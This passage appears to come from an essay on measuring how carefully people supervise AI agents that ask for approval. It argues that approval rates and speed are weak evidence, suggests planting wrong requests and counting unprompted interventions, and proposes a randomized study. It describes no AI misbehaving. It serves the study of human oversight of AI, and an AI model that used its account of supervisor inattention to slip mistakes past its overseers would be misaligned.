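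Approval rates are easy to count, but a high rate is weak evidence of careful supervision. Suppose the clerk in the benefits office supervises an agent that prepares payments and asks for her approval before each one, and 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong. Her approval rate is 100% if she approves everything without reading it, 99% if she catches half of the wrong payments and approves the rest, and 98% if she catches all of them. An employer could not use the rate to tell careless supervision from perfect supervision without also knowing how many requests should have been refused.

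Speed is also a poor guide, because a clerk who approves payments faster each month may have become an expert or may have learned which click makes the request go away, as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. A high volume of requests could also cause the alert fatigue seen in clinics. To tell expertise from inattention, an employer could plant a few wrong payments among the requests, with a safeguard to stop them from going out, and count how many she refuses.

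Planted requests would test only how she responds when the agent prompts her. If the agent misreads a claimant's income at an early step and requests approval only for the final payment, the amount may look reasonable, and she will find the mistake only if she opens the claim herself. An employer who wants to know whether she is waiting for prompts therefore needs a record of how often she inspects or stops the agent's work without being prompted.

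Interruption counts are hard to compare between beginners and experienced users. An experienced user might let an agent run without approving each step and interrupt it when something looks wrong, while a beginner deals with every problem at an approval request. The experienced user would then interrupt more often, which could mean that she supervises better, or only that she checks steps after they run instead of before. A better measure is the share of mistakes she catches, and whether she catches them before they do damage.

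The disruption caused by stepping in probably matters with agents too. If stopping an agent means losing an hour of its work, a supervisor with a mild doubt may let it continue, like a driver who doesn't intervene because they would then have to reactivate the automated steering. It would be easier to act on a doubt if the agent could pause, accept a correction and carry on.

Researchers could randomly assign people to agents that ask about every step, only risky steps, or none, and follow them for several weeks. They would plant the same mistakes in all three groups, at both risky and other steps. If people wait to be asked, those whose agent asks only about risky steps would keep catching mistakes there but check the other steps less and less. The group whose agent never asks would show whether people also check less over time when there are no requests to wait for.
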